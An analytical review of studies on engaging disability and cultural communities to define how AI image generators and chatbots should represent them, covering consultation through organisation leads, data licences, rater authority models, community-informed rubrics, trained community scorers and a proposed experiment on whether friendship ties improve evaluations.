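*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes a much closer partnership, in which a Microsoft team worked with three disability organisations to define how image generators should portray their members. The team treated each organisation as a proxy for a "bounded" community, one with a defined membership and existing ways to discuss and negotiate. It did this to avoid assuming that people share an identity just because they share a disability. Blind people in Kenya, for instance, may use different devices from blind people in the United States and want to show the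 world different things.

Microsoft had already reviewed images from 662 prompts about disabilities, and the results were particularly poor for people with dwarfism or visual impairments. The team then found organisations through Microsoft's own connections and an international charity. Each organisation signed a contract that paid for its time. Each also had a community lead, who gathered members' views and conveyed them to the developers. The leads volunteered for the role and worked on the project three days a week for three months.

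| | Visual impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | Over 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges | Over 600 members | Over 7,500 members, mainly families |
| **Lead's position** | Runs assistive technology programmes; there for 3 years | Co-founder; there for 12 years | Administrative manager; there for 18 months |
| **People consulted** | 16, at a full-day workshop | 57, in individual and group interviews | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs |
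| **Groups absent** | Rural members, younger children and students | Elderly members | LGBTQ members, the inclusion director and the young adults coordinator |
| **Effect on the lead's chosen themes** | High | Medium | Low |

The Microsoft team built a web tool, the Community Library Creator, while the project was under way. It took each lead through six steps:

1. *Pinboard.* The lead picked about ten photographs that represented the community well, and explained what was good about each and what outsiders should learn from it.
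2. *Magazine.* The lead laid out an imaginary magazine with a cover and five feature pages, to work out which themes mattered most.
3. *Outreach.* The lead consulted members in the organisation's usual way and revised the themes.
4. *Library.* The lead collected photographs for a dataset of 400, sorted by theme and sub-theme. With five themes and four sub-themes in each, every sub-theme would have 20 photographs.
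5. *Annotation.* The lead wrote down why each photograph was a good representation, and labelled up to five important people, animals or objects in it. A language model turned these explanations into prompts.
6. *Rating.* Three image generators each made pictures from 100 of the prompts, and the lead rated the results from 1 to 5. Developers can use such ratings to train scoring models.

The team began with photographs because colleagues had given answers that were too abstract when asked directly about values. "Independence", for example, could mean almost anything until someone chose a picture to represent it. The team also removed clearly offensive images before the rating step so that the leads could concentrate on what good representation looked like.

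The leads knew things an outsider would probably have missed. One generated picture showed a teacher of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard. The Kenyan lead objected that she looked like a child in uniform and could easily fall off the stool. People of short stature usually use a folding stool with a second step. The American lead wanted some pictures to include passers-by staring at a person with dwarfism. She hoped for a more accepting world, but she thought pictures without staring would hide part of her community's history.

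Consultation mattered most at the organisation for people with visual impairments. Its workshop participants were young adults with formal jobs in Nairobi. Some feared that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, although they recognised that leaving them out could marginalise rural members. The lead didn't want to impose either view. He proposed asking rural members, and holding another workshop if the disagreement continued.

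After the main consultation, the lead visited rural areas to collect photographs and, partly by luck, met many visually impaired farmers. He had assumed that visually impaired people didn't farm, but now he added farming to the library. A developer working only from the Nairobi workshop might never have learned about these farmers.

The 16 people at the workshop also differed from most of those the organisation serves, who are learners in schools and colleges. He later photographed some of the children in their classrooms, with their guardians' approval, but being photographed is different from helping to decide what the pictures should show.

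In the United States, the lead consulted only people who held positions in the organisation, and her themes changed little. She may already have understood the members well, or board members and committee chairs may see things much as an administrator does. The study didn't compare her themes with the views of ordinary members, so it can't show which explanation is right. All three leads were satisfied with how the finished libraries represented their communities, but Thieme and colleagues report no similar rating from the members.

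### Who the organisations counted as members

These organisations included people who did not have the disabilities themselves. The lead for people with visual impairments counted sighted teachers and students as part of the community. He also chose a photograph of a technician repairing braille machines because he valued the work that makes inclusive education possible. The American organisation included many relatives of average height.

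This fits the part of Etzioni's definition that concerns ties between people. The average-height father of a girl with dwarfism may attend the organisation's conferences every year and have close friends there, while a man with dwarfism in the next town may never have met another member. If ties matter, the father has the better claim to belong, although only the other man has dwarfism.

Ties to a community don't determine who should speak on every question. The father can say a lot about family life, but people with dwarfism have the stronger claim to judge whether a picture of an adult with dwarfism looks childish. If an organisation's members are mostly relatives, a simple vote could give them control over how people with the disability are depicted. That probably didn't happen in the American consultation, where the vast majority of participants had dwarfism. Other organisations may differ,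 so a developer should ask which of the people consulted have the disability.

A "bounded" community also need not be a community in the narrow sense. Anyone who pays the American organisation's fee can be on its membership list without knowing another member, and most of its 7,500 members must be strangers to one another. The researchers did not measure ties among members in any of the three organisations. The families who return to the American organisation's conferences year after year may well form a community within it, as may the people who meet at the Kenyan short-stature organisation's sports events.

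The two organisations for people with dwarfism described themselves differently. The Kenyan lead preferred the term "people of short stature", and the American lead "people with dwarfism". The Kenyan lead emphasised education, professional success and the cultural heritage of 42 tribes. The American lead emphasised family, friendship and celebration, and wanted to show a range of ages, races and types of dwarfism, of which there are about 400. Both included work as a theme. The Kenyan lead chose leadership roles such as politician and informal jobs such as tea picking, while the American lead wanted people doing ordinary work.

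Each organisation had only one lead, so some of these differences may come from the leads themselves. But a developer who recruited "the dwarfism community" as a single group would have had to choose one name and one set of priorities for both organisations, or invent a compromise neither had asked for.

### The case for and against organisations as proxies

An organisation can reach people whom a developer would struggle to find. The leads spoke local languages and knew which members or regions others tended to overlook. Without them, a researcher from Microsoft's Cambridge office could hardly have persuaded blind farmers in a Kenyan village to appear in an AI dataset.

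Organisations can also make decisions that a sample of individuals can't. The lead for people with visual impairments asked members whether someone who donated a group photograph could give consent for everyone in it. They agreed to leave out photographs that showed strangers, and to ask permission from relatives and other people they knew. A survey could have counted opinions, but respondents would have had no way to adopt a common rule.

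The main danger is that the lead becomes a gatekeeper. The American lead said that she "got to decide on behalf of the dwarfism community" how to describe the people in the photographs. Members who donated pictures had asked whether the researchers would choose the words, and she felt it was reassuring to tell them no. It is better for her to have that power than for Microsoft to have it. But Thieme and colleagues don't describe the members voting to give her a mandate, and people with dwarfism who weren't members couldn't have given her one.

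Sharing members' experiences doesn't give a lead a mandate either. Two of the three leads belonged to the disability group they represented. This helped them notice details such as the unsafe stool, but it didn't give them permission to decide for everyone else. A lead without the disability could have a better mandate if the members had chosen and could replace that person.

A lead also has to please several people at once. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which staff had incentives to put their own leaders and the AI developers ahead of community members. The risk grows when the developer pays. Microsoft paid for work that took three days a week for three months, which the organisations could not reasonably have done for free. But Microsoft also set the task, the structure of the library and the number of photographs. An organisation that hopes for another contract has a reason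 not to call the whole project a bad idea. A developer can reduce this pressure by paying for the consultation in advance and letting the organisation keep the money even if it rejects the project.

Consulting an organisation also misses people who never joined. They may dislike its politics, live too far away, be unable to afford the fee, or not want to join a club based on disability. Members who left after a quarrel are no longer there to object either, which is the kind of exclusion Young warned about. A developer can reach both groups with an open call for comments on the finished themes.

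The word "organisation" can be as vague as "community". Microsoft's page about the Community Library Creator, *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*, includes a caption that describes photographs from libraries "created by advocacy organizations" and credits the prosthetics company Ottobock as one of the providers. Ottobock's customers don't elect its management. A membership association is a better proxy for a community, because its members can vote out the leaders or stop paying their fees.

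An association accountable to its members is usually the best available proxy for a community on questions of identity, but its answer is still that of one association. A developer who publishes that answer should state how many members took part and who was absent, as Thieme and colleagues do, and should not present it as the view of everyone with the disability.

### Formal and informal authority

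A developer who gets an organisation's approval also needs to know how much that approval means to its members. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) went back to the same three leads and interviewed each for about 90 minutes on how their organisations make decisions, especially about data.

The American organisation's board decides important matters by majority vote, following a standard manual of meeting procedure. It votes on matters such as whether outsiders may survey the members and whether to join a major external project. Formally, a developer needs to persuade only the board.

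In practice, others have power too. Members whose families have belonged for generations, known as "legacies", have extra influence. Places on the committee that runs the national conference depend partly on "who knows who". The board has the final say over the conference, but the committee moved the registration data to a separate website that the board couldn't access. The board and staff have tried to regain control by pointing out that they are legally responsible for the organisation. They have found this difficult because the organisation depends on volunteers and can't simply give them orders.

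If the board had promised a developer some of the conference data, the promise would have been formally valid, but the board might have been unable to keep it. A developer should therefore ask who has the right to sign, who holds the data, and who would have to do the work.

Leaders can also misjudge what members will accept. When the American organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter, some members objected publicly or wrote to say they no longer wanted to belong. Members filed complaints about one another's conduct. The organisation put some people on probation and stopped selling one supplier's products. Five years later, some of those on probation were only beginning to return. The lead said members tend to hear any public statement as made on behalf of them all. The organisation has since become more cautious about controversial topics, and Choksi and colleagues think this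 affects how openly its leaders discuss sharing data for AI.

If leaders avoid subjects that might split the membership, developers will hear less about the disagreements that do exist. Members may be silent on a question because they all agree, or because their last argument about it was too painful to repeat.

The Kenyan short-stature organisation also seeks consent informally. It often asks in large WhatsApp groups whether it can share members' details, for instance when a job or training place comes up. Choksi and colleagues see this as a sign of trust and openness. It may be, but anyone who refuses does so in front of the whole group, which could be hard for a person who depends on it for friends or work. For photographs that could end up in an AI model, a lead should also offer members a way to refuse privately.

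At the organisation for people with visual impairments, a contractor once contacted families without going through the staff, which confused the parents. The organisation now gives everyone involved training on the rights of children and disabled people. A gatekeeper would have protected these families, but could also stop a critical parent from speaking to a developer, so the organisation should tell families how to contact the developer directly.

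### What an organisation can enforce after releasing its data

The contracts called for the organisations to release their datasets openly. Choksi and colleagues therefore helped the leads write licences setting the terms on which others may use the photographs. After a 90-minute lesson on copyright and data sharing, each lead spent an hour with a researcher, using a worksheet to choose and rewrite clauses.

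The leads could start from either of two standard licences published by the nonprofit Creative Commons. The first, CC0, lets anyone use the material for any purpose without giving credit. The second, CC BY-SA, also allows almost any use, but users must credit the source and share anything they make from it on the same terms. All three leads chose CC BY-SA, because it seemed to give their communities more ownership and control. They then added their own conditions:

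- The organisation for people with visual impairments allowed AI training and work on accessibility but banned any modification of the photographs. Its lead worried about strangers turning pictures of disabled people, especially children, into jokes.
- The Kenyan short-stature organisation allowed a wide range of uses but banned surveillance, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify the people shown.
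- The American organisation banned use by the media and by for-profit organisations, along with any use in pharmaceuticals or entertainment. It has long refused to help market treatments for dwarfism, because its members are proud of who they are and don't want anyone to "correct" them.

A general-purpose licence would probably not have mentioned pharmaceuticals, and a developer making a neutral list of harmful uses might even have counted medical research as a benefit. Whether to mention pharmaceuticals depends on a group's history and values.

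But the added conditions conflict with the CC BY-SA licence, which explicitly allows people to modify the material and use it commercially. One organisation banned modification and another banned for-profit use. Someone who sees only the CC BY-SA label could reasonably assume that both are allowed. Taken literally, the American ban also excludes the companies that make the leading image generators unless they get separate permission, so the pictures might never improve the systems that prompted the project. An organisation in this position needs to decide which companies, if any, may use its material, and needs a lawyer to write a single consistent licence.

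Enforcement is harder still. One lead asked whether the conditions were "just suggestions" and whether the organisation or Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, would check that people followed them. Choksi and colleagues had no complete answer. A licence gives an organisation grounds to object when it discovers misuse, but a small charity has little money for lawyers, and the person misusing the photographs may live in another country. The charity may also never discover the misuse, since a finished model doesn't come with a list of the photographs it was trained on.

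Microsoft says the organisations own their libraries, can decide whether and how to share them, and can remove a person's pictures if that person later changes their mind. Removing a picture prevents further downloads from the library, but it does not affect copies that other people have already made or models already trained on them.

An organisation has most control before it releases anything. It can show members examples of possible misuse before asking for their consent, and leave out photographs that would do serious harm if someone ignored the licence. It can also use a platform, such as Hugging Face, that lets it require people to apply for access, since turning down a suspicious applicant costs far less than taking one to court.

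## Putting a community's judgement into AI evaluation

For image generators to get better at depicting the people in a community's photographs, members' judgement has to inform the tests that developers use to compare models and filter their output. A licence doesn't achieve this, even if everyone obeys it. No community lead has time to look at every picture a generator makes, so most of these tests have to run automatically, and someone has to decide what counts as good.

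### Deciding what to measure, then how

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend evaluating generative AI in stages, as social scientists do when they measure something abstract like democracy. Systematisation turns a vague idea into a definition precise enough to measure. Operationalisation then turns that definition into a measure, such as instructions for human raters or a scoring model.

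The main example is text that demeans social groups. "Demeaning" can mean many things, so a team first chooses which groups to cover, perhaps women, disabled people and people over 40. It then lists patterns that a reader could point to in a text, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. Finally, it decides how to combine these patterns into a score, and the simplest way is to add up how often they appear. If a chatbot's answer compares disabled people to animals once and to broken machines twice, it scores 3.

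Once the definition is systematised, the team operationalises it by first deciding who will do the counting. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns in language, members of the groups know how the words feel, and crowdworkers are cheap but need more training. The team also writes instructions with examples and runs a pilot to find out where raters misunderstand the instructions.

A disabled reader might object that one comparison to a disease is worse than two comparisons to machines, or that the list leaves out the pitying tone she meets most often. She can make either objection without knowing how to train a model. If the team builds a classifier without first writing a definition, it still makes the same choices, but only engineers can find them. This is why Wallach and colleagues think separating the stages lets more people take part.

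The stages also affect each other. If raters can't agree on what a pitying tone is, the team may drop it from the definition. A developer could remove a part for being hard to measure even if it was the part members cared about most, so a community that helps write a definition should ask to see any later changes.

### Three reasons to rely on a rater's answer

Developers who ask people to rate examples should know why their ratings count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. The paper is about the ratings that companies use to train chatbots, but the distinctions also apply to evaluation because scoring models learn from ratings too.

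In the *extension* model, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT in 2022. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

In the *evidence* model, raters tell the developer something it doesn't know. This can be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a population's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

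In the *authority* model, raters have a right to settle the question. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions bind people who would have decided differently.

| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom to choose** | People who judge as the developer would | People with relevant knowledge, or a representative sample | A random or representative group |
| **When raters disagree with the developer** | The developer can overrule them | The developer has a reason to think again | The developer has a reason to comply |
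| **When raters disagree with each other** | Someone has probably made a mistake | On facts, someone is wrong; on opinions, the disagreement is a finding | The group needs a fair way to decide |

A stakeholder panel fits the evidence model because its members notice different faults. Coyne argues that for this purpose a wide range of raters matters more than an exact match with the population. But the organiser picks the members, so they have no authority to make decisions for other people.

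On questions of fact, it also helps if raters don't influence one another. Suppose 11 people each have a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a picture shows a usable device. The majority will be right about 75% of the time if they judge independently, but only 60% of the time if ten of them follow the eleventh. For a group of close friends, the figure will probably be in between, so a developer who wants facts from a community should collect members' answers before they talk to each other.

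It is less obvious which model fits a community's view of how it should be shown. Coyne puts offensiveness and cultural appropriateness under evidence, because a community's standards already exist and a developer can find out what they are. That fits a Kenyan lead's judgement that a stool was unsafe for a teacher of short stature, since other members would probably have seen the problem immediately. But when blind people at a workshop in Nairobi disagreed about showing rural life, there was no settled standard to find, so someone had to decide. Coyne accepts that authority can be appropriate where reasonable people disagree and no existing standard settles the question.

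A community needs no mandate to supply evidence about standards it already has, but it does need one to exercise authority over standards it has yet to set. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just from being an annotator. In Coyne's view, raters have authority because they are a random or representative group and because the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgements. Consent and democratic representation can also give people authority in general, so an elected community lead might have a claim to authority that a hired rater lacks.

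The developer's agreement matters as much as the members'. Coyne warns of "misattribution", in which a company claims to have deferred to its raters while keeping control of the outcome. If a filter then blocks the wrong pictures, the company can blame a community that never had the power to change the filter.

### Rubrics from people who share an identity

Nari Johnson and colleagues used the evidence model in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They worked with 10 blind and low-vision people in the UK, 8 current or former residents of the Indian state of Kerala and 9 of neighbouring Tamil Nadu. They defined a community as people with a shared cultural identity and treated each participant as an expert on their own experience rather than a representative of everyone else. The participants did not otherwise know each other.

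The researchers chose two objects for each group:

- For blind people in the UK, a guide cane and a braille notetaker.
- For Kerala, the Kasavu saree, which is white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.
- For Tamil Nadu, the *pallanguzhi*, a board game played with shells or seeds, and the *mridangam*, a drum.

In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at 10 pictures of each assistive device or 16 of each Indian object, some real and some generated. Blind participants heard descriptions instead. Everyone said whether each picture could represent the object to the public, then listed what a good picture must include. All three groups cared about whether the object would work and whether people could tell it apart from similar things. For example, one participant said "it's just a saree" if it lacks the white cloth and gold border.

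The researchers turned these discussions into six rubrics with 48 yes-or-no criteria in total. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion for its object. The guide cane, for example, must have a tip and must not look like a wooden walking stick.

They also asked GPT-4o to write its own rubrics. Its saree rubric was quite close to the participants'. But its braille notetaker rubric required a display for visual feedback, which doesn't help someone who can't see it, and its mridangam rubric left out the black disc on the drumhead that gives the drum its tone.

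When a researcher applied the participants' rubrics to the workshop pictures, the results matched the majority opinion for more than 80% of them. This is a weak test, as the researchers acknowledge, because the rubrics came from the workshop discussions of those same pictures. Participants also disagreed on a third of the pictures, so the majority opinion leaves out a good deal of what they thought.

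The rubrics also hide some of the disagreement, because the researchers left out criteria that participants strongly disagreed about. One was whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. In Britain, red bands on a white cane usually signal that the user is deafblind, so leaving out a disputed criterion could mean leaving out the one that matters most to a small minority. The rubric also rules out decorative stripes like those on a candy cane, and an automated judge might reject a deafblind person's cane for breaking that rule.

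The team then tested whether GPT-4o could apply the rubrics to 300 new pictures, 50 of each object. The model agreed with the researcher who had run the relevant workshop on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. However, image generators draw most of these objects so badly that a machine could often match that rate by rejecting every picture, as the last column shows.

| | Pictures the researcher passed | Agreement between GPT-4o and the researcher | Agreement if a machine rejected every picture |
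|---|---|---|---|
| **Guide cane** | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| **Braille notetaker** | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| **Pallanguzhi** | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| **Mridangam** | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| **Kasavu saree** | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| **Chundan Vallam** | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o had higher overall agreement than a machine that rejects every picture only for the guide cane. Such a machine would never find a good picture, so overall agreement is a poor guide when nearly all the pictures are bad. Looking at good and bad pictures separately is more informative. The researcher passed nine of the 50 pallanguzhi boards, and GPT-4o recognised only about two of those nine. GPT-4o also passed about a sixth of the racing boats, though none deserved to pass.

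The judge agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 43% of the time on the shape of the boat's stern and 39% on whether braille cells were valid. Participants had often said that the features it judged badly were very important. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a newer one may identify shapes more accurately. A developer would still need to check each criterion, because a judge can have a good average score even if it is often wrong about braille.

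These rubrics contain knowledge that the AI-written ones lacked, but 27 people recruited largely through the researchers' own networks can't show what most blind people in the UK or most residents of two Indian states want. By the narrow definition, the study consulted members of three large populations but no community. It didn't need a community because it sought individual knowledge, but the researchers themselves decided to drop disputed criteria. A group with its own way of settling disagreements could have decided what to do about the red tape.

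### One lead's ratings as the group's voice

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* reports work with the three disability organisations in Kenya and the United States, which could settle disagreements in this way. The researchers wanted to measure "preferred representation", the way a community wishes to appear in pictures. Each organisation's lead had already systematised this concept by consulting members for months and building a library of 400 photographs. The researchers then operationalised it by training a separate scoring model, or Community Scorer, for each organisation.

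Each lead was supposed to rate 300 generated pictures from 1 to 5. One group provided fewer, and its scorer was unreliable. The leads gave each picture a single overall rating because earlier trials with other methods had failed. They found it hard to say whether a picture that made a disabled adult look like a child was worse than one that left out the disability, and they couldn't judge representation separately when the picture was badly drawn.

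An overall rating also allows for trade-offs. The lead for people with visual impairments would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a blind student using a device in an inclusive Kenyan classroom, even if the device is shown slightly wrong. A rubric that requires every criterion to be met would reject that picture.

The researchers built each scorer from Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model that takes both pictures and text. They trained it to reproduce the lead's rating from a picture and its prompt. They used 70% of the ratings for training and the rest to choose the best version, which took two to three and a half hours on a single chip. They then tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new pictures per group, made from simpler prompts such as "A blind person cooking" and rated by the same leads.

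The main result is a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two judges' rankings agree. If a lead prefers picture A to picture B, the pair is in the same order when the scorer also gives A the higher score, and in the opposite order when it gives B the higher score. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of 1 means the judges agree on every pair, and 0 means the scorer does no better than a coin toss. A tau of 0.50 means about 75% of pairs are in the same order and 25% are in the opposite order.

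The best standard metric overall was LLaVAScore, which asks a general AI model how well a picture matches its prompt.

| | Visual impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Community Scorer, tau** | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| **LLaVAScore, tau** | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| **Phi-4 without the leads' ratings, tau** | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| **Pairs the Community Scorer put in the lead's order** | 61% | 68% | 75% |
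| **Pairs LLaVAScore put in the lead's order** | 58% | 60% | 67% |

(The percentages ignore ties, so they are approximate. For the Kenyan group with visual impairments, another metric, CAIRE, did slightly better than LLaVAScore, at 0.17.)

The model clearly learned from the leads' ratings, because without them it did no better than chance. The evidence that the scorers beat LLaVAScore is weaker. If there were no real difference between them, gaps at least this large would occur by luck with probabilities of 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. The last figure would usually count as significant, but three comparisons give three chances of a lucky result, so the researchers required a probability below about 0.017, and none of the gaps met that standard. The abstract's statement that the scorers align "significantly better" than other widely used metrics is therefore too strong for LLaVAScore, the best of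 those metrics. All three gaps favour the scorers, though, and a test with more pictures might confirm them.

The researchers also used the scorers as filters, keeping only pictures scored 4 or 5. The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of the pictures, whether good or bad. The Community Scorers let through 20% to 50% of the pictures that the leads had rated 1 or 2, and 69% to 90% of those they had rated 4 or 5.

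The value of such a filter depends on how many of the generator's pictures are bad. Suppose a generator makes 60 bad pictures and 40 good ones. With the best figures from both ranges, 12 bad and 36 good pictures get through, so a quarter of the pictures a user sees are bad. With the worst figures, 30 bad and about 28 good pictures get through, so slightly more than half are bad. A developer would also need another filter for sexual or violent pictures, because the researchers removed most of these before the leads saw them and did not test the scorers on them.

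### Testing a scorer against the person who trained it

For each scorer, the same lead provided the training and test ratings, so the results show how well the scorer learned that person's judgement. If a lead disliked pictures of sport, a scorer that copied this dislike would do better on the test, even if most members loved sport.

The researchers justify using a single rater by citing Coyne's authority model. They argue that the leads earned the authority to speak for their communities by building agreement among members before rating anything. The lead for people with visual impairments, for example, consulted more than 50 people while making the library. But this idea of authority is looser than Coyne's, which relies on a representative group. It is also unclear whether the members authorised the leads to rate pictures for them.

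It might be more accurate to treat the leads as a source of evidence about what their community believes. Coyne notes that some people may be unusually good at detecting this, and someone who has spent three months asking members about photographs is a strong candidate. If the leads have authority, their ratings can stand even when most members would have rated the pictures differently, but ratings treated as evidence could be wrong, and a developer should check them.

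One lead rated some pictures again after six months. The researchers measured his consistency with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one. The lead's agreement with his own earlier ratings was only moderate, at 0.54, and the scorer's agreement with him was 0.24. The researchers did not collect repeat ratings from the other two leads.

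Most of his changes were by one point, and he had good reasons for several, such as noticing a blindfold he had missed or a cane that made no sense in the scene. The researchers see this as a sign that his judgement had become more refined. If they are right, the scorer was trained on ratings he would no longer fully agree with.

This also limits how well any scorer can do, since a model can't be expected to agree closely with someone who agrees only moderately with himself. In this group, better agreement with the lead was less clearly linked to better filtering, which the researchers attribute to more varied preferences within the community. But only one person rated the pictures, so the ratings could not directly show differences between members, and his own inconsistency might explain the result just as well.

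To find out more, the organisation could draw twenty members at random and ask each of them to rate the hundred or so test pictures, which they could do privately in an afternoon. If the scorer's ratings matched the members' about as well as they matched the lead's, the lead would be a good guide to what members think. The scorer would have learned the lead's own taste if its ratings matched his but not theirs. The exercise would also show which pictures members disagree about.

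Another weakness of scorers, which rubrics don't share, is that they produce a number without reasons. A blind person who reads the guide cane rubric can object to a particular line, but a member who disagrees with a Community Scorer's number can only dispute the library and the ratings behind it. A developer could use both, with a rubric for features that must be right and a scorer for the overall impression.

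### Pooling the judgement of strangers

Earlier projects collected opinions from people who had no organisation in common. For *STELA*, Bergman and colleagues used a sociological idea of community that includes "affective links" and a strong collective identity. They then hired a recruitment company to find 44 people in four groups: women, African Americans, Latinas and Latinos, and Southeast Asians. The discussions took place between December 2022 and March 2023.

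The participants met online in groups of four to six for 90 minutes and discussed chatbot answers chosen because they were neither obviously harmless nor obviously offensive. The researchers turned the discussions into rules for chatbots. Participants used two letters in place of their names, which protected their privacy but gave them little chance to form the links that the definition mentions. The rules are better described as the considered views of 44 people than as the views of four communities.

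In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked members of the public to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that a language model learns to follow. As *C3AI* (2025) summarises the process, people proposed principles and voted on them, then the researchers chose principles based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them, and trained a model on the result. Four of the researchers did the rewriting, so the public had a large part in the systematisation but did not make the final decisions.

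*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this process involves a kind of majority rule. That is reasonable for deciding whether chatbots should give legal advice, since the answer affects everyone, but it works badly for questions about a small group. If 1,000 people vote on how an image generator should show people with dwarfism, and five of them have dwarfism, the other 995 will decide. Separate scorers for each community avoid this problem, but someone then has to choose which communities get their own scorer.

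### Benchmarks built with communities

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 involve people in making benchmarks, and most describe their work as community-based. Siddarth, who helped lead the work on the public constitution, is also one of the researchers behind Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in India. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work on Samiksha was divided between organisations and individuals.

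Five health organisations told the researchers what people ask about and what makes an answer useful. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, such as whether eating papaya leaves helps with dengue fever. Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

The organisations contributed to the systematisation, and the workers contributed to both stages. The workers were aged 19 to 36, nearly all had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They can probably judge well whether an answer in Malayalam sounds natural, but they may know much less about the problems of the poor and rural people whom some of the organisations serve. The organisations were short of money and staff, as the researchers knew, but received no payment.

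Accuracy is the weakest part of the design. The workers judged from general knowledge whether the medical information seemed correct. In Coyne's terms, this is a question of fact, and raters need relevant expertise to answer it. A confident, fluent answer with the wrong dose of a medicine could be rated highly.

Two AI models also rated the answers. Their ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human ratings. The AI judges gave nearly everything high marks, while people's ratings varied much more. Hamna and colleagues conclude that people and AI models rate quality differently. Some of the variation in the human ratings may also be noise, and measuring how much would require repeat ratings by the same people. Either way, a developer can't assume that an AI judge will reproduce Indian users' judgements just because its rubric is based on local advice.

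*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on disagreement. The researchers involved 59 people from 19 countries in designing and testing a way to judge how image generators show different cultures. Participants in the early workshops concluded that only members of a culture should evaluate pictures of it. The researchers, who come from several countries, then assessed pictures of their own cultures and invited others from the same cultures to confirm or add to their views. The method combines scores with written explanations, and it reports disagreement within a culture as well as between cultures. A single score would hide that disagreement, but a developer who needs a filter will still have to decide whose view to follow.

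Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) use "community" more loosely still in *MonitrLLM*, which describes "community-centered" software that lets people submit their ChatGPT conversations, say what they were trying to do and report how it went. They tested it for two weeks with 26 students recruited through course announcements at an American university. The students rated their satisfaction with the conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, yet 23.1% of their tasks failed. A test based on satisfaction alone would have missed these failures. The finding depends on asking each user about their own goal, and it would be just as useful if the students were strangers.

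Other benchmarks also draw on local or personal knowledge. *Going PLACES* (2026) presents roughly 26,000 examples of image generator failures, collected in the Global South with an effort to reach beyond the biggest cities. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) is a Dutch adaptation of an English test based on biases that LGBTQ+ people reported. In Iceland, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that tests made with native speakers were clearly better than uncorrected machine translations.

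### How to test whether ties matter

None of these studies isolates the effect of members' ties on the quality of an evaluation. The Icelandic result shows the value of knowing a language. Hamna and colleagues cite earlier research by Hall and colleagues that shows the value of knowing a place, since people living outside a region were more likely to accept stereotyped pictures of it than people who live there. But someone can know a language and a place very well without having ties to other members of the community.

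Comparing the rubrics with the Community Scorers can't show whether ties make an evaluation work better either, because the two projects also differ in the countries and subjects they cover, the number of people who made the judgements, the time they spent and the kind of test they produced.

A direct test would have to keep people's identity and knowledge the same and vary only whether those in the room care about one another. Researchers could do this with four associations of blind people, each with several hundred members:

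1. In each association, ask members privately whom they care about, and use the answers to find 12 separate circles of six friends.
2. Choose six of the circles by lottery and keep each one together as a panel.
3. Split up the other six circles and form six new panels, each with one person from every circle. Check that nobody in a new panel has named anyone else in it.
4. Ask everyone to rate the same generated pictures alone.
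5. Give every panel the same amount of time to discuss the pictures and write a rubric, with a facilitator who doesn't know which kind of panel it is.

Each association would provide 72 people and 12 panels, for a total of 288 people and 48 panels. Everyone would be a blind member of an association and have close friends in it, so the two kinds of panel should differ on average only in whether friends sat together.

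The researchers would then need to define a good evaluation without assuming that friends produce one. They could apply each panel's rubric to new pictures and compare the results with ratings from randomly chosen members who were not on any panel. They could include known faults, such as a braille cell with seven dots, and count how many each panel noticed. They could also compare people's private ratings with their panel's rubric to see how often the rubric omitted a minority view.

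Friends might do better on some of these measures and worse on others. They may be more willing to explain an unpopular opinion and look for a compromise, or they may keep quiet to avoid an argument. If their rubrics matched the wider membership better but missed more faults, a developer should ask close groups how they want to appear and ask people who don't know each other to check the devices. If both kinds of panel did equally well, a developer could no longer justify choosing a close-knit group on the grounds that it gives better ratings, though the group might still have the best claim to decide.

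The researchers could also average the private ratings, as in a survey, to test whether discussion adds anything. They should set the measures in advance and compare whole panels, since six people who have talked to one another don't give six independent results. With 24 panels of each kind, the study would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations, so detecting a smaller one would require more associations. Each association's lead could also rate the same pictures, to test how closely one person's judgement matches that of the members.
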